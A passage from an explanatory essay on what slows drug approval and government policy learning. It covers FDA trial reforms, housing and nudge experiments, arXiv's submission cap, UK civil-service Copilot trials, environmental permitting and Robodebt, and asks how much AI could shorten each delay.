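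Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor whom Primack and Rychlewski interviewed, fears that AI will help mainly with statistics and FDA paperwork. The large costs come from negotiating with hundreds of hospitals and enrolling patients there. AI could draft the contracts with hospitals and search medical records for suitable patients, but the hospitals' lawyers would still have to sign and the patients agree to take part.

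### The case for caution

David Siderovski, a pharmacologist who has worked with AI drug companies, told Rogelberg that drug development has deliberate bottlenecks to ensure that drugs are safe and effective. Some of the rules add little delay compared with the harm they prevent. In 2006, doctors in London gave an experimental antibody to six healthy men about ten minutes apart. All six suffered organ failure but survived. If the doctors had waited a day after the first man, the other five would not have been harmed. First trials of risky drugs now usually include such a wait, which adds days to a ten-year process.

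Phase 3 causes a far longer delay, and whether to remove it is harder to judge. If the FDA approved every drug that passed Phase 2, patients would get the good ones more than four years earlier. But by BIO's figures, only about 52 percent of those drugs now go on to win approval. Companies or regulators reject the rest, and doctors would have no reliable way to tell which ones those were. A company already selling its drug would also have little reason to pay for a trial that might show it was useless. Some earlier heart drugs improved a marker but killed patients, which suggests that some drugs approved after Phase 2 would do serious harm.

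Even large trials miss rare side effects. About 15,000 people received Moderna's vaccine in Phase 3. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of them had could still affect 1 person in 5,000. After the rollout, doctors carefully monitored millions of people and found that mRNA vaccines can cause inflammation of the heart, at a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 in the young men most at risk. The vaccine was still well worth having, and a longer trial of the same size would not have found the problem. Faster approval makes careful monitoring after the rollout more important.

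Reformers reply that delays also cause deaths. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, 10,000 people die for each year it is delayed. Regulators have a reason to be too careful, because everybody can see the victims of a bad drug but nobody can identify the people who died waiting for a good one. The two sides are partly talking about different delays. Shortening a contract negotiation from eight months to one puts no patient at risk, and the reasons for keeping Phase 3 trials don't justify the paperwork around them.

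### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

Several of the FDA's recent changes speed up its own work. In May 2025 it began using AI in its reviews, and in June it announced vouchers for selected companies, promising them a decision in one to two months. A normal review takes ten months after the FDA accepts an application, or six for a priority drug, so a voucher saves four to nine months, which is at most 7 percent of the average time from Phase 1 to approval.

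In December 2025 the FDA accepted an AI tool for use in drug trials for the first time. The tool, AIM-NASH, helps pathologists score liver biopsies from patients with a severe form of fatty liver disease. Pathologists often disagree about the same biopsy, which makes a drug's effect harder to detect. If the tool makes scores more consistent, a trial needs fewer patients to detect the same effect and can finish sooner.

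FDA leaders announced what may be the most far-reaching change in February 2026, when they said that one main trial, with supporting evidence, would be enough for most drugs. The FDA had traditionally required two, though it already accepted one for many cancers and rare diseases. A useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking effective in one trial, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two. If half of the drugs entering Phase 3 work, and a trial detects 90 percent of those, about 3 percent of the drugs that pass a single trial would be useless. If only one drug in ten works, the share rises to 20 percent. A single trial is therefore a reasonable test only if strong earlier evidence suggests that the drug works.

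Dropping the second trial saves money more reliably than time, because companies often run both trials at once. It would save time when the two trials compete for patients. The drug company Generate plans to enrol 786 people in each of its two asthma trials. If it ran only one and recruited at the same overall pace, it could finish enrolling about a year earlier.

For some very rare diseases, an ordinary trial is impossible. In early 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy that a team had designed in six months for his mutation, which no other available patient shared. That November, FDA leaders proposed a route to approval for such treatments. A company would show that the therapy corrects the known cause of the disease, treat several patients in a row, and keep collecting data after approval. This would remove most of the waiting for diseases with one well-understood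 genetic cause. It would help much less with Alzheimer's disease and most cancers, because researchers still need trials to find out whether they have the right target.

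## Why governments learn slowly, and what AI changes

The FDA makes companies test a drug against a placebo, but nobody ran a comparable test before the agency decided to accept one main trial instead of two. It will take years to see whether more useless drugs are approved. Likewise, in most government decisions, officials choose a rule for everyone and then have to judge it without a comparison group.

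Governments can be slow to adopt AI in their own offices because adoption depends on purchasing, training and routine. They can also be slow to find out which policies work, and giving every official an excellent AI system would not fix that. A ministry might use AI to draft a housing law in an afternoon but still have to wait 20 years to learn how the law affected children.

### Why policies are hard to learn from

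Many effects of policy take a long time to appear. A new way of teaching reading may not change anyone's earnings until the pupils are adults, and by then ministers may have changed the curriculum several more times.

There are also few cases to compare. The United States has only 50 states, and AI can't change that. Even if 25 of them, chosen at random, adopted a policy and the rest did not, a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is nearly as large as the ordinary differences between states. Researchers can detect smaller effects by using data on individuals or on each state's past.

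Governments rarely assign policies at random. States that raise their minimum wage tend to be richer than states that don't, so their economies would probably have developed differently anyway. Other things also change at the same time as the policy. The main insurance provisions of the Affordable Care Act took effect in 2014, when the country was still recovering from a deep recession, so some people gained insurance from the law and others from new jobs.

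People can also agree on the numbers but disagree about whether a policy worked. In 2008 Oregon had too few places in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, so it allocated them by lottery. This gave researchers a randomised experiment. After about two years, the people who got insurance had less depression and far fewer ruinous medical bills, but their blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar had not clearly improved. Supporters of Medicaid cited the improvements in depression and medical bills, while opponents cited the lack of clear improvement in physical health.

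### A housing experiment from 1992 to 2015

Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment, avoided most of these problems but still took 23 years. Poor families in public housing could enter a lottery for vouchers usable only in neighbourhoods with little poverty.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Congress authorises the experiment |
| 1994–1998 | About 4,600 families in five cities enter the lottery |
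| 2003 | First evaluation: safer neighbourhoods and better mental health, but no gain in adults' earnings |
| 2011 | Final official evaluation: still no gain in earnings, and none in children's test scores |
| 2015 | The economists Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz find that children who moved before they were 13 earn 31 percent more in their mid-twenties |

For over a decade, the best evidence indicated that moving did not raise a family's income. Test scores would not have helped as an early marker, because anyone who used them to predict the children's earnings would have concluded that the children gained nothing.

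The 2015 result is imprecise. The estimated gain was about $3,500 a year, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $700 to $6,300. Researchers could hardly have had the result much sooner, because a child who moved at eight in 1996 turned 24 in 2012, the last year of tax records in the study. Instant analysis by AI would have saved about three of the 23 years.

### Experiments that change little

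Some policies give results much faster. A nudge is a small change in how a government presents a choice, such as a simpler letter about an unpaid fine. Officials can send different versions to people chosen at random and count the payments within three months. Nudges like this should be among the policies governments can learn from most quickly.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest American nudge units, which are teams that apply behavioural science to public services. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from about 17.5 to 18.9 percent. In nudge trials published in academic journals, the average gain was 8.7 points.

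DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70 percent of the gap, and that differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. Journals prefer clear positive results, and small studies often get those by luck. Suppose a nudge really adds 1.4 points and researchers test it on 400 people in each group. The result will be statistically significant only if chance inflates it to about 5.3 points, almost four times the true effect. If journals publish only the significant results, readers will think the nudge is far more powerful than it is.

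Governments began using nudges before this correction appeared. By 2017 hundreds of organisations around the world had taken up behavioural science, according to *Scaling Nudges* (2025). An AI model that learned about nudges from journals would overestimate their effects, as other readers do. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the average effect in the government trials, most guessed too high, but the staff of nudge units, who had seen the failures as well as the successes, were almost exactly right.

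A 1.4-point gain from a nearly free letter is still worthwhile if someone keeps sending the letter. For *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos asked 30 American cities what they had done after 73 nudge trials that ran from 2015 to 2019. Two to six years later, the cities were using the tested nudge in 27 percent of cases.

| Trials in which | Share adopted |
|---|---|
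| The nudge seemed to make things worse | 25% |
| It seemed to help, but the result could be chance | 25% |
| It clearly helped | 30% |
| The city employee who worked on the trial had left | 19% |
| That employee was still there | 33% |
| The city had created a new letter or email for the trial | 12% |
| The city had changed one that it already sent | 67% |

Whether a city kept using a nudge after its trial depended mostly on whether it already sent a letter that staff could edit. The strength of the evidence made little difference. The gap between existing and new messages appears even within the same city, so it does not just reflect better-run cities. It also appears for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, so postage does not explain it. DellaVigna and colleagues blame inertia. When a trial ended, a letter that already existed went out again with its new wording, but nobody had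 the job of sending a letter created for the trial. As a result, the cities got about a third of the improvement they could have had from the nudges that worked.

Other organisations have similar records. Of 41 development projects tested with American aid money, 24 percent later reached more than a million people. China's central government did better. It tried 633 policies in some regions and then extended 54 percent of them to the whole country. These figures measure different things, but none is evidence that a successful test usually leads to wide use.

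When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt successful nudges, stronger evidence and reminders came last, and having leaders make adoption a priority came near the top. AI could write ten versions of a letter in a minute and analyse the results overnight, but it would help more if it could take over the whole mailing, so that continuing to send a new letter needed no extra staff.

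### A rule that gave results within weeks

An institution can get feedback quickly when it controls a rule and counts the results itself. arXiv is a free website where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, and volunteers check that each submission is suitable. Monthly submissions doubled between September 2016 and September 2024, to 20,569. In the next two years they nearly doubled again, to 40,363, and generated almost 9,000 support tickets in a month. arXiv reported these figures in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), where it also announced that from 1 October it would accept only two papers a month from each submitter.

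The first result was public within six weeks. The preprint server received about 42,000 papers in October, a record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The limit may have worked better than the record suggests. October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose by less than 1 percent. October is also usually busier. In 2024 submissions rose by about a sixth from September to October, and a similar rise in 2026 would have brought about 47,000 papers. The limit may have kept out a tenth of them, or growth may have slowed for some other reason. But the rule is easy to get round, because it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expected large collaborations to take turns submitting.

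arXiv also had concerns besides the number of papers. It called the limit a stopgap while it improved its checking, so the number of support tickets may be a better measure of success. Avasthi (2026) objects to the aim itself, because the amount of science on the site now depends on how much time volunteers have instead of how much science people are doing. Like larger institutions, arXiv has trouble deciding what its rule achieved, but it can change the rule and count again a month later.

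### AI assistants in the British civil service

Governments have also struggled to learn whether AI helps their own staff. From October to December 2024, Britain's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 officials in 12 organisations Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. Its report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), says that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year, and that 82 percent did not want to go back to working without it. The time savings were based on a survey in which 7,115 users estimated their own savings by choosing from ranges. In a 2025 statement to the UK Parliament, a minister called the methodology "robust".

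The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same experiment but also did its own evaluation. It asked its 1,000 users to record, for one week, how long each task took with Copilot and how long it would have taken without it. The analysts counted the time as a loss if the user discarded the result or did the task only because Copilot was there, so 20 minutes spent on an unneeded picture counted as minus 20 minutes.

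*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) found small time savings on most tasks, especially writing, but scheduling and making images took longer. It found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reported that users made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed corrections.

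These results conflict less than they seem to. An official can save 26 minutes and spend them checking Copilot's work or writing more emails, in which case the department gains little. But the department's study could easily have missed a real gain, because its evidence on productivity was thin. It had about 300 diaries and a few interviews, and only six of the people interviewed were colleagues without Copilot.

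The best of the three evaluations, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (January 2026), compared 1,716 users with 2,535 similar staff who did not have Copilot, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. The savings were still self-reported, though, and most users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, so they may have been keener on AI than the comparison group. Britain has more than 500,000 civil servants, so the Government Digital Service could have avoided this difference in enthusiasm by giving its 20,000 licences to volunteers chosen at random and comparing them with the volunteers who missed out.

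Hill (2026), in *Why we need a Scaling State*, concludes from the three different answers that how a department introduces AI matters. That may be true, but the departments also measured different things, which alone could explain the differences.

Evaluations also arrive late. The Department for Business and Trade tried out Redbox, an AI tool it had built itself, from December 2024 to March 2025. The department's evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), appeared on 28 September 2026, 18 months after the trial ended. By then the government had replaced the department, and AI developers had released several generations of better models. Decisions about staff also came before the findings. In July, Civil Service World's *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026) had objected to an "AI-enabled" restructure of the department.

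The newest evidence is about particular jobs. Government programmers saved 56 minutes a day in a trial of AI coding tools (Markson, 2025, *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*). That is about twice the saving in general office work, and it fits the pattern that AI helps most where people can check its output quickly. In October 2026, the National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* gave other departments an example to follow, an AI tool that transcribes probation officers' meetings. One of the five steps it asks them to consider is sustaining the benefits, which the American cities failed to do with their letters.

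Ministers expect larger effects. In June 2026 David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, said that AI would save the Ministry of Justice "thousands of days" of staff time and cut court delays, according to Civil Service World's *Lammy* (2026). Even 9,000 days would be about 45 minutes for each of the ministry's roughly 90,000 staff. Cutting court delays also requires judges, lawyers and free courtrooms.

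### What AI can shorten in environmental permitting

Permitting makes it easier to see which delays AI could remove. A 1970 law requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of a large project, such as a power line across federal land, before approving it. Agencies write an environmental impact statement for the projects with the biggest effects. Statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, by the White House's count. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline and a limit of 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects.

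The table divides the 54-month average given earlier into steps. The times are rough estimates, and the third column assumes very good AI that officials are willing to use.

| Step | Months | Months with AI | What sets the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what to study, with the public and other agencies | 4 | 3 | Notice periods and meetings |
| Survey land, water and wildlife | 12 | 12 | Seasons |
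| Model the effects and write a draft | 16 | 4 | Officials' checks |
| Take public comments | 2 | 2 | Rules on consultation |
| Answer the comments and revise | 14 | 4 | Negotiation and officials' checks |
| Wait, then decide | 6 | 3 | A required waiting period and officials' decisions |
| Total | 54 | 28 | |

On these estimates, AI cuts the time almost in half, and nearly all of the saving comes from writing and analysis. The periods fixed by rules are fairly short. Fieldwork takes longer, because biologists have to look for nesting birds in spring and for rare plants when they flower. Good records from earlier projects could replace some of these surveys.

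Lawsuits can add far more. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, found that environmental cases that reached appeals courts between 2013 and 2022 ended on average 4.2 years after the agency finished its review. Agencies won about 80 percent of them. If a project had to wait that long, AI would cut its total time from about 104 months to 78, or by a quarter. Fear of lawsuits also leads agencies to write longer statements. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in these cases, which may save more time than any AI tool.

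AI will also help a project's opponents. Agencies have to respond to every substantive comment, and anyone can now use AI to write a long, well-researched objection in minutes. If comments increase as quickly as arXiv submissions have, agencies could lose much of the time AI saves them.

### Protection or accumulated procedure

Some slow steps protect people from the government's mistakes. In 2016 Australia automated its search for people it had overpaid in benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The system spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while out of work.

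Staff used to check such cases with employers before demanding money. Without that check, the government went from handling about 20,000 cases a year to sending as many as 20,000 letters a week. It raised unlawful debts of about A$1.76 billion against more than 400,000 people before abandoning the method in late 2019, during a court challenge. The old check was slow, but it would have caught the error one case at a time. The right to a hearing before the government takes something away serves the same purpose.

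Consulting people who will live beside a new power line can help because they may know things that planners don't, and they may accept a decision more readily if someone has listened to them. Caution also makes more sense when a decision is hard to reverse. Restoring a wetland takes much longer than dropping arXiv's limit, which could be done next month.

Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the civic technology group Code for America and served in the Obama White House, thinks much of the delay protects nobody. Her book *Recoding America* (2023) describes agencies that add rules for decades and seldom remove any. In 2020 she helped lead a team that tried to clear a backlog of more than a million claims at California's unemployment office. The rules took so long to learn that staff still regarded a claims worker with 17 years' experience as a newcomer. AI could help such workers find the right rule,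 but it could also make it easier for agencies to keep rules they ought to repeal.

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that adding procedures to government agencies often makes government less fair and less legitimate. Lawyers tend to answer each complaint about an agency by adding a procedure, expecting it to help. But companies with good lawyers can use every extra step to delay a rule they dislike, and delay can weaken legitimacy because the public also judges a government by whether it gets things done.

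Pahlka also argues that rules become more rigid as they pass down a hierarchy, so a flexible law ends up as a checklist. British purchasing of AI is a good example. Hill, whose work on the subject had support from the consulting firm Accenture, writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are missing from the main supplier lists that departments use to buy technology. The law allows more flexible ways to buy, but purchasing teams still expect a long competition, and nobody wants the blame for choosing the wrong supplier. In a survey of 1,265 civil servants, 30 percent said they used AI at work, and 59 percent of those at least sometimes used tools their department had not provided. Slow purchasing may therefore have made data less safe. By contrast, US federal agencies can buy ChatGPT for $1 a year under a central deal.

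Both sides can be right, because they mostly have different procedures in mind. Checking a debt with an employer protects a person who could lose money they need for rent, while an eight-month competition to buy a chatbot protects very little. Permitting is harder to judge, because the same kind of lawsuit that saves a river can also delay a wind farm.

Removing procedures would not eliminate all of the slowness, though. No law stopped the American cities from continuing to send the letters that had worked, and doing so would have cost almost nothing, but in most cases nobody had the job of sending them.
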